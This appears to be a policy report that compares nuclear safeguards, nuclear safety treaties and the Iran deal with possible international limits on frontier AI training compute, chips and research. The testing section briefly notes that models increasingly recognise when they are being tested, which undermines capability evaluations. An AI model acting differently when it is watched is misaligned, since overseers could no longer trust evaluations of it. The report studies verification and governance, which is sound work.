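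This is close to what New START did when it counted missiles and launchers but not warheads in storage. In one respect, chips would be easier to track than nuclear material. Baker points out that far fewer companies and places produce the most advanced ones. But inspectors can detect secret uranium enrichment from particles found some distance from the plant, and a training run leaves no such particles.

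Counting chips could therefore help to limit the training of new frontier models. It would do much less to limit existing models, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that better algorithms will likely eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If that is right, counting chips would help for a while but could not support a permanent ban.

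Chips also pose a problem that missiles did not. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on research by Vaynman and Volpe, who argue that arms control works best when outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology is not closely integrated into the rest of the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, so the paper argues that arms control for it is unlikely to succeed. A rule covering only the few largest training runs would come closer to meeting the second condition, since most businesses that use AI never carry one out, but outsiders would still have difficulty telling military uses from civilian ones.

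### Can a treaty restrain private companies?

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but companies build frontier AI and own most of the equipment. Fujimoto and Benz, citing Kissinger and Allison, note that companies competing for the lead may give too little weight to national interests. A government that signed a limit would also be committing firms that might oppose it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is evidence against part of this objection. It covers private plants in nearly every country through national law, and inspectors have worked in them for almost thirty years without destroying the industry. American chemical manufacturers helped design the inspections and supported ratification, partly because the convention restricts trade in some listed chemicals with countries outside it. International inspectors also check many private nuclear companies.

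These firms, however, could keep their main business, because chemical weapons were a negligible part of the chemical industry. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, rely on more capable models to attract investors and customers. The convention is therefore good evidence that companies can tolerate inspections, but weaker evidence that they would accept a cap on capabilities. The US government had two models withdrawn within days in June 2026, so the companies' consent may not be necessary. But a government that regards its AI companies as a national asset would still have to want to restrain them.

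### Can a treaty keep up with AI?

The first treaty to reduce long-range missiles took nine years to negotiate, and even New START, which built on it, took about one. Frontier developers can release several generations of models in that time. New technology can also make a treaty's limits outdated. Aircraft took about twenty years to displace the battleship, which the naval treaties had limited, and a compute cap might become outdated much sooner.

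One way a treaty can cover new methods is to define the prohibition by purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Governments did not have to amend it to make the nerve agent used in Salisbury in 2018 illegal, although they later added that family of chemicals to the convention's Schedule 1. An equivalent rule for AI might ban developing any system able to cause certain kinds of harm. It would cover new methods automatically, but inspectors would have to judge what a model can do.

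A treaty can also let an official change its numerical limits quickly. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would allow the head of a new agency to change a compute threshold at once if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's executive council approved it. The draft models the agency's structure on the OPCW, but the OPCW's members first changed the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals in 2019, more than twenty years after the convention took effect. Rival governments may be reluctant to let an international official immediately tighten limits on their most valuable technology.

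Some states have banned a weapon before anyone used it widely. The draft treaty cites the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which prohibits lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. This shows that governments do not always wait for a catastrophe, but they gave up very little, because the protocol bans one narrow and repellent weapon and leaves them every other use of lasers.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) rates the conditions for restraining AI as worse than those behind successful nuclear, biological and chemical agreements on most of eight dimensions. The ratings are qualitative, and Soviet violations make it odd to count biological weapons as a clear success. But it is plausible that the conditions are worse for AI, particularly because, as Baker observes, governments negotiated nuclear arms control after the danger of the weapons had been clearly demonstrated,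 while some risks from AI are still speculative.

Fujimoto and Benz conclude that it may be too early for AI arms control. They point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than agreed limits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that steering AI towards forms that favour defenders may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities, but says this needs more research.

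Baker is more optimistic about limits if governments prepare for them. He recommends developing ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and starting with an incomplete verification system with the legal authority to expand. Each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one, which taught states that they could tolerate inspectors. States also needed leaders willing to admit inspectors, as Mikhail Gorbachev was in 1987.

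## What do nuclear safeguards and nuclear safety rules show?

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" refer to the International Atomic Energy Agency, a body affiliated with the United Nations. The agency does two jobs that comparisons with AI often merge. Its inspectors carry out safeguards, the accounting and inspections that verify compliance with a limit by checking whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency also provides the secretariat for conventions on nuclear safety, under which governments review how they each regulate their reactors, but each government decides which reactors may operate.

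### How safeguards work

The limit comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because they had tested them before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire any and accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five nuclear-armed members promise to negotiate on disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

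The NPT forbids making a nuclear weapon but does not cap how much nuclear material a country may own, so countries can keep much of the ability to make one. Japan, for example, legally owns more than 40 tonnes of plutonium, enough for thousands of bombs.

Safeguards begin with a declaration. A government tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has, where it is, and how each facility that handles it is designed. Each facility then keeps accounts and regularly takes stock:

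missing material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg. It should have 510 kg left. If it can find only 507 kg, the other 3 kg may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly off, or someone may have taken it.

The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, but the IAEA's figure allows for losses during manufacture. Inspectors also have to detect missing material before the country can turn it into a weapon. IAEA guidelines therefore call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, according to the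 Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

Accounting alone is too imprecise for the largest plants. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1% could lose track of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore compare the accounts with their own measurements and samples, and leave cameras and tamper-evident seals to record what happens between visits.

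If the inspectors find a serious problem, they report it to the IAEA's director general, who takes it to a board of 35 countries. The board can declare the country in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council. The IAEA cannot impose sanctions itself, and any permanent member of the council can veto them.

### What Iraq changed

Until the 1990s, inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared, because they assumed that a government that cheated would divert material from its declared stock. Iraq belonged to the NPT and let inspectors visit its main nuclear research centre, where they found nothing seriously wrong. But it spent the 1980s secretly building equipment to enrich uranium, some of it at undeclared sites and some in other buildings at the same centre. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them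 far wider access.

Governments responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that accepts it must also declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit undeclared locations, usually with 24 hours' notice. When they are already inspecting a site, they can visit other buildings there with as little as two hours' notice. They can also take swabs, which may reveal particles of enriched uranium years later.

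The Additional Protocol is voluntary. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but Brazil and Argentina, which both enrich uranium, have not. The old rules already allowed the IAEA to request a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but the agency had rarely done so.

An AI treaty that let inspectors into only declared data centres would repeat the weakness in nuclear safeguards that Iraq exploited. Widening the inspectors' access would probably take a scandal, and even then it could take years. After Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered in 1991, governments took six years to agree on the Additional Protocol, which gave nuclear inspectors broader access.

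### What North Korea got away with

In North Korea, the inspectors detected the problem early. The government told them in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one operation. Their samples indicated several operations, which suggested that the government had hidden some plutonium. The IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT.

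The board referred the matter to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. The United States then negotiated a deal in 1994 that froze North Korea's plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed after eight years, and North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The council imposed broad sanctions only after that test, and North Korea then carried out five more. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

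More intrusive inspections would have made little difference after 1993, since everyone already knew that North Korea was in breach. The major powers could not agree on a punishment severe enough to change its mind, and a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery fire. A state that broke a limit on AI might be much more powerful than North Korea, and if it was the United States or China, it could veto any UN sanctions.

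### How governments review reactor safety

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, covers civilian power reactors on land. It requires each government to license and inspect reactors and to be able to suspend or revoke a licence (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Convention on Nuclear Safety Text*). The regulator must be separate from any body that promotes nuclear power. If an old reactor cannot be made safe enough, the government should plan to shut it down, but it may consider the economic and social effects when deciding how soon.

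The convention therefore requires every member to have something like a conditional limit in its own law. It does not set the level of danger at which a reactor must close, and no foreign inspector decides whether a reactor has reached that level. The preamble calls the treaty an "incentive Convention" that commits countries to principles rather than detailed standards. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010), a review by the US Congress's audit office, explains that negotiators wanted to attract countries with potentially unsafe Soviet-designed reactors.

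The IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024) sets out how governments review one another's performance every three years. Each government submits a national report at least seven and a half months before the review meeting. The others can send written questions until four months before the meeting, and answers are due one month before it. At the meeting, officials present their reports to a group of other countries and take more questions. The discussions are confidential, but the IAEA publishes each country's report afterwards unless that country objects.

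Members face no penalties for failing the review, and they settle disagreements by consulting one another. According to a summary published by the IAEA, they acknowledged that they had to rely on the accuracy and completeness of what each country told them.

Participation is uneven. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026) on the latest meeting, in April, records that 87 of the 98 members attended. Thirteen submitted no report, but this matters less because none of them has a nuclear power plant. Another 11, including China, submitted theirs late. Members answered all but 79 of the 5,481 written questions they received, though a third of members asked none. Iran is a more serious gap, because it has a nuclear power plant but is not a member.

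The review also depends on each government controlling its own reactors. Ukraine told the meeting that it had lost control of its Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in an armed conflict and could only partly meet its obligations. Russia has occupied the plant since 2022. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) complained that Russia's presence prevented Ukraine's authorities from regulating it. The other members could condemn the situation but had no means of changing it.

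### The design standard that failed

An earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, and more than 160,000 people fled nearby towns. Switzerland later proposed adding a binding design standard to the convention. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) on the resulting conference, the standard would have required new plants to be designed to avoid releases "causing long-term off-site contamination". Governments would also have had to apply this objective when looking for improvements to existing plants.

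Diplomats quoted in Nasralla's *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015) said the United States and Russia opposed the amendment. Some opponents argued that national parliaments would take years to ratify it, and that stricter terms might put off countries already reluctant to submit to full reviews. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, thought many governments feared the cost of refitting old plants. A European diplomat quoted in elEconomista's *US Europeans row over postFukushima nuclear safety step* said the amendment's opponents saw it as "a matter of national sovereignty".

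The conference had decided to act by consensus, so a few opponents were able to block the amendment. In February 2015 its members instead adopted the Vienna Declaration, which is not legally binding. The declaration contains a similar objective for new plants. It calls for regular safety assessments of existing plants and for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". Members also agreed to report on how they were applying these principles.

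Wanner called the declaration a success for Switzerland, according to ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. He had some reason to, since the reviews now cover most of what Switzerland wanted. But even after one of the worst nuclear accidents in history, a government can reject an improvement as too expensive without breaking international law.

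### Does peer review change what countries do?

The best evidence in favour of the reviews comes from the participating countries. GAO surveyed 64 members, and nearly all of the 32 that replied considered the convention useful for safety at home and abroad. Chinese and Pakistani representatives told GAO that the convention had influenced their governments to make their regulators more independent and effective. After other members asked questions in 2008, the United States agreed to discuss stricter radiation limits with its states and plant operators.

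These are mostly the opinions of officials who run the process, and half the members did not reply. The national reports contained no agreed measures of performance, so GAO could not compare safety before and after a review. Half the respondents thought this made the convention less useful.

Japan is an important counterexample because peer review did not make its nuclear regulator independent. Japan had taken part in the reviews since they began in 1999, but in 2011 the regulator still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, despite the convention's rule on separation. The Fukushima accident that year led Japan to set up an independent regulator eighteen months later, in 2012.

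Reviews seem to work better when outsiders visit the plant and return later. The IAEA sends teams of experts to power plants at their governments' invitation, usually with a follow-up visit 18 months later. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews* reports that, by the follow-up, operators had resolved or were making satisfactory progress on over 95% of the issues. That figure comes from the IAEA itself and includes unfinished work, and governments that invite these teams are probably more willing than most to act on their advice. It is still better evidence than a survey because the teams checked the plants in person.

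### Reporting a nuclear accident

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, and it took effect in October.

A country must immediately notify the IAEA and any states that might be affected if an accident could send enough radiation across a border to matter for safety. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then details such as the likely cause, the weather and the radioactive material involved. Accidents with nuclear weapons are exempt, although the five nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily.

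Within months, Chernobyl led to a binding duty to report accidents, but governments did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, eight years later. They have never agreed on a binding design standard. Each step required governments to give up more control over their reactors, and they were slower to accept it.

Governments can stay silent about an accident even when they have a clear duty to report. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, most likely to Russia's Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied responsibility and no government reported an accident. The radiation was too weak to endanger anyone in Europe, so Russia could have argued that the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident did not apply. The US-China channel for AI incidents does not yet have a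 published definition of an incident, and an AI system that misbehaves inside a laboratory would not set off detectors in another country.

### The 2015 Iran deal

The nearest nuclear equivalent to a capability limit is the agreement Iran reached in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. The NPT only forbade Iran to make a bomb, but this deal also capped its ability to produce the material for one, in return for sanctions relief.

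Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and weapons designers prefer about 90%. The deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67% for 15 years. Uranium at 3.67% has already had roughly 70% of the work needed to reach 90%, because enrichment is hardest at the beginning, when centrifuges have the most unwanted material to remove.

The cap on enrichment therefore also needed a cap on the stockpile. Iran could keep 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. That much gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, of which 7.4 kg is uranium-235 at 3.67% enrichment. A significant quantity is 25 kg, so Iran could not have made a bomb from its permitted stock even if it had wasted none of it. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia to get below the cap.

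Iran also cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 and accepted restrictions on developing better ones. American officials estimated that its breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, rose from two or three months to about a year. The caps were meant to give other governments that year to respond.

Under the Iran nuclear deal, inspectors monitored the whole supply chain, from uranium mines to centrifuge workshops, so Iran would have needed a secret version of each to cheat without being detected. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol, and a dispute over access to a suspicious site could last no more than 24 days. A Security Council veto could not block the return of UN sanctions, because if a participant complained of a serious violation, sanctions would return automatically unless the council voted to keep them lifted.

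The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits, although Iran twice slightly exceeded the limit on heavy water, which some reactors use. Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the caps would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. The deal was a political commitment, not a treaty, so he did not need the Senate's consent to leave.

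Iran kept to the caps for another year, then began exceeding them one by one in July 2019. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, began enriching to 60% that April, and removed many of the IAEA's cameras in 2022. By 2025, American intelligence estimated that its breakout time was probably less than a week.

### Inspections in Iran since the bombing

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

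The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running, but EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA cannot establish how much of Iran's enriched uranium remains or where it is. The agency's last estimate, which dates from 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%. At 60%, that amount would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has likewise said it could be enough for up to ten bombs.

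Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions in September 2025 through the deal's special procedure, which no country could veto. Russia and China refused to recognise the result, and the inspectors did not regain access to the bombed sites. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026.

The two sides blame each other for the loss of monitoring. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting on 19 November. Inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. Grossi told the Security Council in October that granting access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

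Iran says it has not suspended its commitments under the NPT (Grenada Chronicle, *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb*, 2026), but it refuses to discuss inspections while the United States threatens further attacks. Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, reports in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, argued that blaming Iran would reverse cause and effect. His argument leaves out that Iran had been reducing inspectors' access for four years before the bombing. But Iran was complying when the United States left the deal, and the last planned inspection fell through because of an Israeli attack.

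Iran has also complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, the Associated Press reports. It wants assurances that nobody will misuse what inspectors learn. Coe and Vaynman identified the same problem in Iraq. A state under an AI treaty could also fear an attack on its data centres, which would make it reluctant to tell inspectors which ones its military depended on.

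The Iran deal is good evidence that a cap on capability can work while its parties want it to, because inspectors could measure compliance and the caps left time to react. But it gives little reason to think such a cap will last. One country's election was enough to undo the deal, and afterwards both the caps and most of the monitoring disappeared.

### What would an "IAEA for AI" copy?

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, made the best-known proposal in May 2023. They wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. Above a certain level of capability or computing power, this authority would require audits, inspect AI systems, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how widely companies could deploy them. The following month, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he was favourable to the idea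 of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.

OpenAI's proposal combines the two nuclear regimes and adds the power to hold back an unsafe model. Its inspections above a threshold resemble safeguards, and its safety standards resemble nuclear safety rules. But the IAEA's safety standards are only advice for most of the world's reactors, and neither regime lets the agency close an unsafe reactor. An authority that could hold back an unsafe model would be closer to a national nuclear regulator, or to the European Commission under the AI Act, than to the IAEA.

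The table shows what an AI agency would do if it copied each nuclear arrangement faithfully.

| Nuclear arrangement | Who checks | What happens after a breach | What an AI copy would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT safeguards | International inspectors | Referral to the Security Council | Check that most countries are not building a forbidden kind of AI |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Other governments, from national reports | Criticism in a confidential meeting | Review how each country regulates its developers |
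| Early notification convention | Nobody routinely | No set penalty | Oblige governments to report AI accidents that could cross borders |
| Iran deal | International inspectors, with wider access | Return of sanctions, without a veto | Cap computing power well below the dangerous level and watch the supply chain |

An AI treaty closely modeled on the NPT would not restrain the leading AI powers. The NPT lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects only some of their civilian sites, under voluntary agreements. An AI version would let the United States and China continue developing AI while other countries accepted inspections. That might slow the spread of dangerous systems elsewhere, but it would not slow the race between the two leaders. Countries that already fear losing access to AI would have good reason to refuse. The United States and China would need to agree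 to limits on each other, as in the treaties that reduced American and Russian missiles.

Copying the nuclear safety convention would be much easier. Governments would report on how they license and inspect frontier developers, and other governments would question them. Most countries would have little to report, which might embarrass some into passing laws. The convention's rule that regulators must be separate from those who promote the technology would also be useful, since governments that oversee AI companies often want those companies to win. But a country could take part in every review without limiting what its companies build.

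*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a stronger version of the nuclear convention's peer review, drawing on the rules for aviation and shipping. An international body would certify that a country's AI regulation met minimum standards, and members would restrict trade with countries that failed. The nuclear convention has no such penalty. The penalty would work best against small countries, because few governments could afford to stop trading with the United States or China.

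Other supporters of international control cite a wider range of precedents. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that governments have managed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the OPCW, which inspects chemical plants. But the rules for nuclear weapons and infectious diseases are very different. Governments forbid most countries to own nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check, while their main rules on epidemics cover reporting and preparing for outbreaks.

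### What could play the part of fissile material?

Safeguards depend on the physical fact that nobody can make a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are difficult to produce and have few civilian uses in large amounts. Inspectors can weigh them, so any material that leaves one building must be accounted for elsewhere.

By contrast, inspectors could not detect the copying of a model's weights by taking inventory, because the original would still be in place. They could record who had access to the model and seal the computers that held it, but an inventory would not show whether these measures had failed.

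AI chips are a more promising candidate, though they resemble centrifuges more than uranium. A centrifuge can do only so much enrichment in a day, and a chip can perform only so many operations, so limiting the number of either machine also limits how fast a country can produce something dangerous. But inspectors can check how centrifuges have been used much more easily than they can for chips, because centrifuges do little except enrich and leave a product that inspectors can sample.

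AI also has no fixed equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear safeguards, which is 8 kg for plutonium. Some critics think that figure is too high, but the amount of plutonium needed to sustain a chain reaction stays the same, while the training compute needed for a given ability falls as algorithms improve. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its threshold to guard against the same danger, and each reduction would outlaw training runs that had been legal. The negotiators of the Iran deal faced a milder version of this problem because better centrifuges would let Iran enrich uranium faster, and they restricted research on them. Inspectors could count the test machines at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. Research on algorithms also needs computing power, but it would be harder to inspect because much of it looks like any other work on the same chips.

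## Could a limit on AI capability be defined and checked?

AI has no close equivalent to the plutonium in a nuclear weapon, so the drafters of an AI treaty would have to choose what to limit: the abilities a model shows in tests, the compute used to train it, the stock of AI chips, or research into better methods. The chosen measure should give inspectors warning before a dangerous system exists, because a trained model is very hard to get rid of. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run the finished model. The parameters of the leading open models fill about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that deleted a forbidden model could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

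### Testing what a model can do

A limit on tested abilities would target the danger directly. For example, a treaty could ban any model that gives an amateur serious help in making a pathogen. The rule would not restrict harmless models, and governments would not need to revise it whenever someone found a cheaper way to train.

But nobody can test a model before it exists, or confidently predict which dangerous abilities it will have.

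Testing can also show that a model is dangerous more easily than it can show that one is safe, because a tester who gets no dangerous help may have asked in the wrong way. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that nobody can yet establish an upper bound on what a model can do, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. New prompting methods can also make an old model perform much better, so a model could cross a capability limit without any change to its parameters.

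Inspectors could partly get round this by testing a model at intervals during training, which would catch abilities that emerge gradually. They would still need a way to decide which training runs to watch, and the obvious candidate is the amount of compute each run uses.

### Calculating training compute

A developer can work out a run's training compute from four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

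Speed here means the chip's maximum rate, and utilisation is the share of that rate that the training run achieves. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

A thousand H100s therefore perform 4 × 10^17 useful operations a second and reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. Sixteen H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 a second and reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days.

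Those two totals are the main thresholds in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the most detailed draft treaty so far. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach them, with the EU's threshold for comparison.

| Training compute | Rule above this amount | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
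| 10^22 FLOP | Draft treaty requires approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | Draft treaty bans further training of existing models | 6 months | 3 days | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Draft treaty bans all training | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU presumes systemic risk | 50 years | 9½ months | 3 days |

A training run at one of the largest data centres could break the draft's ban overnight. Inspectors who visited once a month, as nuclear inspectors do for some materials, would arrive long after the run had finished, so they would have to monitor such sites continuously.

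The times also depend on assumptions about utilisation and number format. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, assuming 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Their treaty counts every 8-bit operation in full, so a company could not halve its official total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

Some developers already keep accounts of this kind. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a new group of models, calculates their training compute using the hardware-based method in the EU's guidelines. It estimates that utilisation was 85% in one stage of training and 35%, plus or minus 16.5 percentage points, in a stage of reinforcement learning. The top of that range is nearly three times the bottom, so a company and an inspector could disagree in good faith about whether a run had exceeded a cap. The developer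 also counted chips that scored the model's answers but did no training themselves, and a treaty would have to specify whether to include them.

With an agreed method, inspectors could know the size of a declared run before it started, but not how capable the model would be.

### Why a fixed threshold wears out

Estimates differ widely on how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement each year, while Barnett reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

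If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold every year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today will take 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years. If it falls sixtyfold every year, the same drop will take less than 14 months. Once the model takes only 10^22 FLOP, a cluster of 16 H100s, which the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, could train it in under three weeks.

Researchers find this rate hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for newer models that match an older one while using less compute, but had too little data to establish whether the improvement depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that it does depend on size. It attributes 88% of its estimated gains, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more in larger runs: the adoption of the transformer (the design behind today's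 language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

If that is right, a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, because developers could no longer work at ever larger scales. A threshold might then last longer than the usual estimates imply. But the treaty's drafters worry about sudden jumps as well as the average rate of progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress. Another such discovery could make a threshold unsafe with little warning.

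Developers can also improve a model after its initial training. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) summarises research in which models improved steadily with more reinforcement learning. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the parameters of many of them. The draft treaty therefore sets a separate, lower cap on further training of existing models.

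A cap on training compute does not limit the compute used to run models, so companies could obey it while their models became more capable by reasoning for longer. *Beyond Training* finds that none of the laws it examines imposes duties based on the compute a model uses after training. Barnett suggests this gap may be manageable if using dangerous amounts of compute to run models requires large clusters, since inspectors would already be monitoring those.

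### Tracking the chips

Governments can count chips before anyone uses them to train a model, and the count shows how quickly a country could train a forbidden model. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors at the factories could record each new chip and track it to a data centre.

Chips already sold are harder to track. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into three tasks: making sure that monitored data centres obey the rules, making sure that new chips go to monitored data centres, and finding chips that are somewhere else. They conclude that finding hidden chips would fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Inspectors can watch a known data centre however small the forbidden run is, but a small unknown data centre looks much like any other building.

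About 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have a known owner, according to figures Koopmanschap and Barten take from the research group Epoch AI. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be.

The paper concludes that outsiders could detect most data centres with the power of about 10,000 H100s if nobody was trying to hide them, but that detection becomes much harder below that size. This figure rests on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. The paper considers only what is technically possible, not legal obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

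This finding is more worrying for a low cap. Ten thousand H100s would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, and 1,000 would take a month, so a data centre too small to find reliably could break the ban. Some other proposals set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s about eight years. A high cap is much easier to check because only an enormous data centre could break it in a reasonable time, but it permits far more capable models. The draft treaty has a low cap, and its requirement to register even small clusters is meant to make up for the difficulty of checking it.

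### Restricting research

A government can't reliably tell from a research proposal how much the work will improve future models. The draft treaty restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) but permits work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. A method that helped a model learn more efficiently from medical records might both improve diagnosis and advance toward ASI.

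Scher, one of the treaty's drafters, asks how inspectors could enforce that boundary, leaving aside where it should lie. Small experiments are a serious problem for enforcement. He cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100 chips. That work took around 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

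However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which are worth pursuing. Scher therefore recommends that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory might still make a discovery, but it would have trouble using it unnoticed in a large data centre.

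Inspectors could also monitor the people who do frontier AI research. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands have the skills to advance it, few enough for governments to interview many of them. His list of 28 measures also includes rewards for whistleblowers and full-time auditors inside AI companies. He guesses that if governments made the research illegal, total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

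AI could undermine such a system by doing the research itself. Frontier companies are already trying to automate the work of their engineers and researchers. A secret project now needs both experts and chips, and any of the experts might talk. If AI systems could replace the experts, investigators would have only the chips to look for. Inspectors could monitor AI systems more intrusively than people, since there would be fewer legal and moral objections, but only if they knew about the chips those systems ran on.

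Scher is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban, and warns that governments could misuse the powers it would give them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. This is a more serious burden than that of a compute cap, which mainly affects a few companies with very large clusters.

### The draft treaty

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Scher and Barnett, wrote the draft treaty in November 2025. MIRI thinks superintelligence built with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe. The treaty would limit compute, chips and research until people could develop superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

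The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that decides by consensus. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections, track chips and adjust the thresholds.

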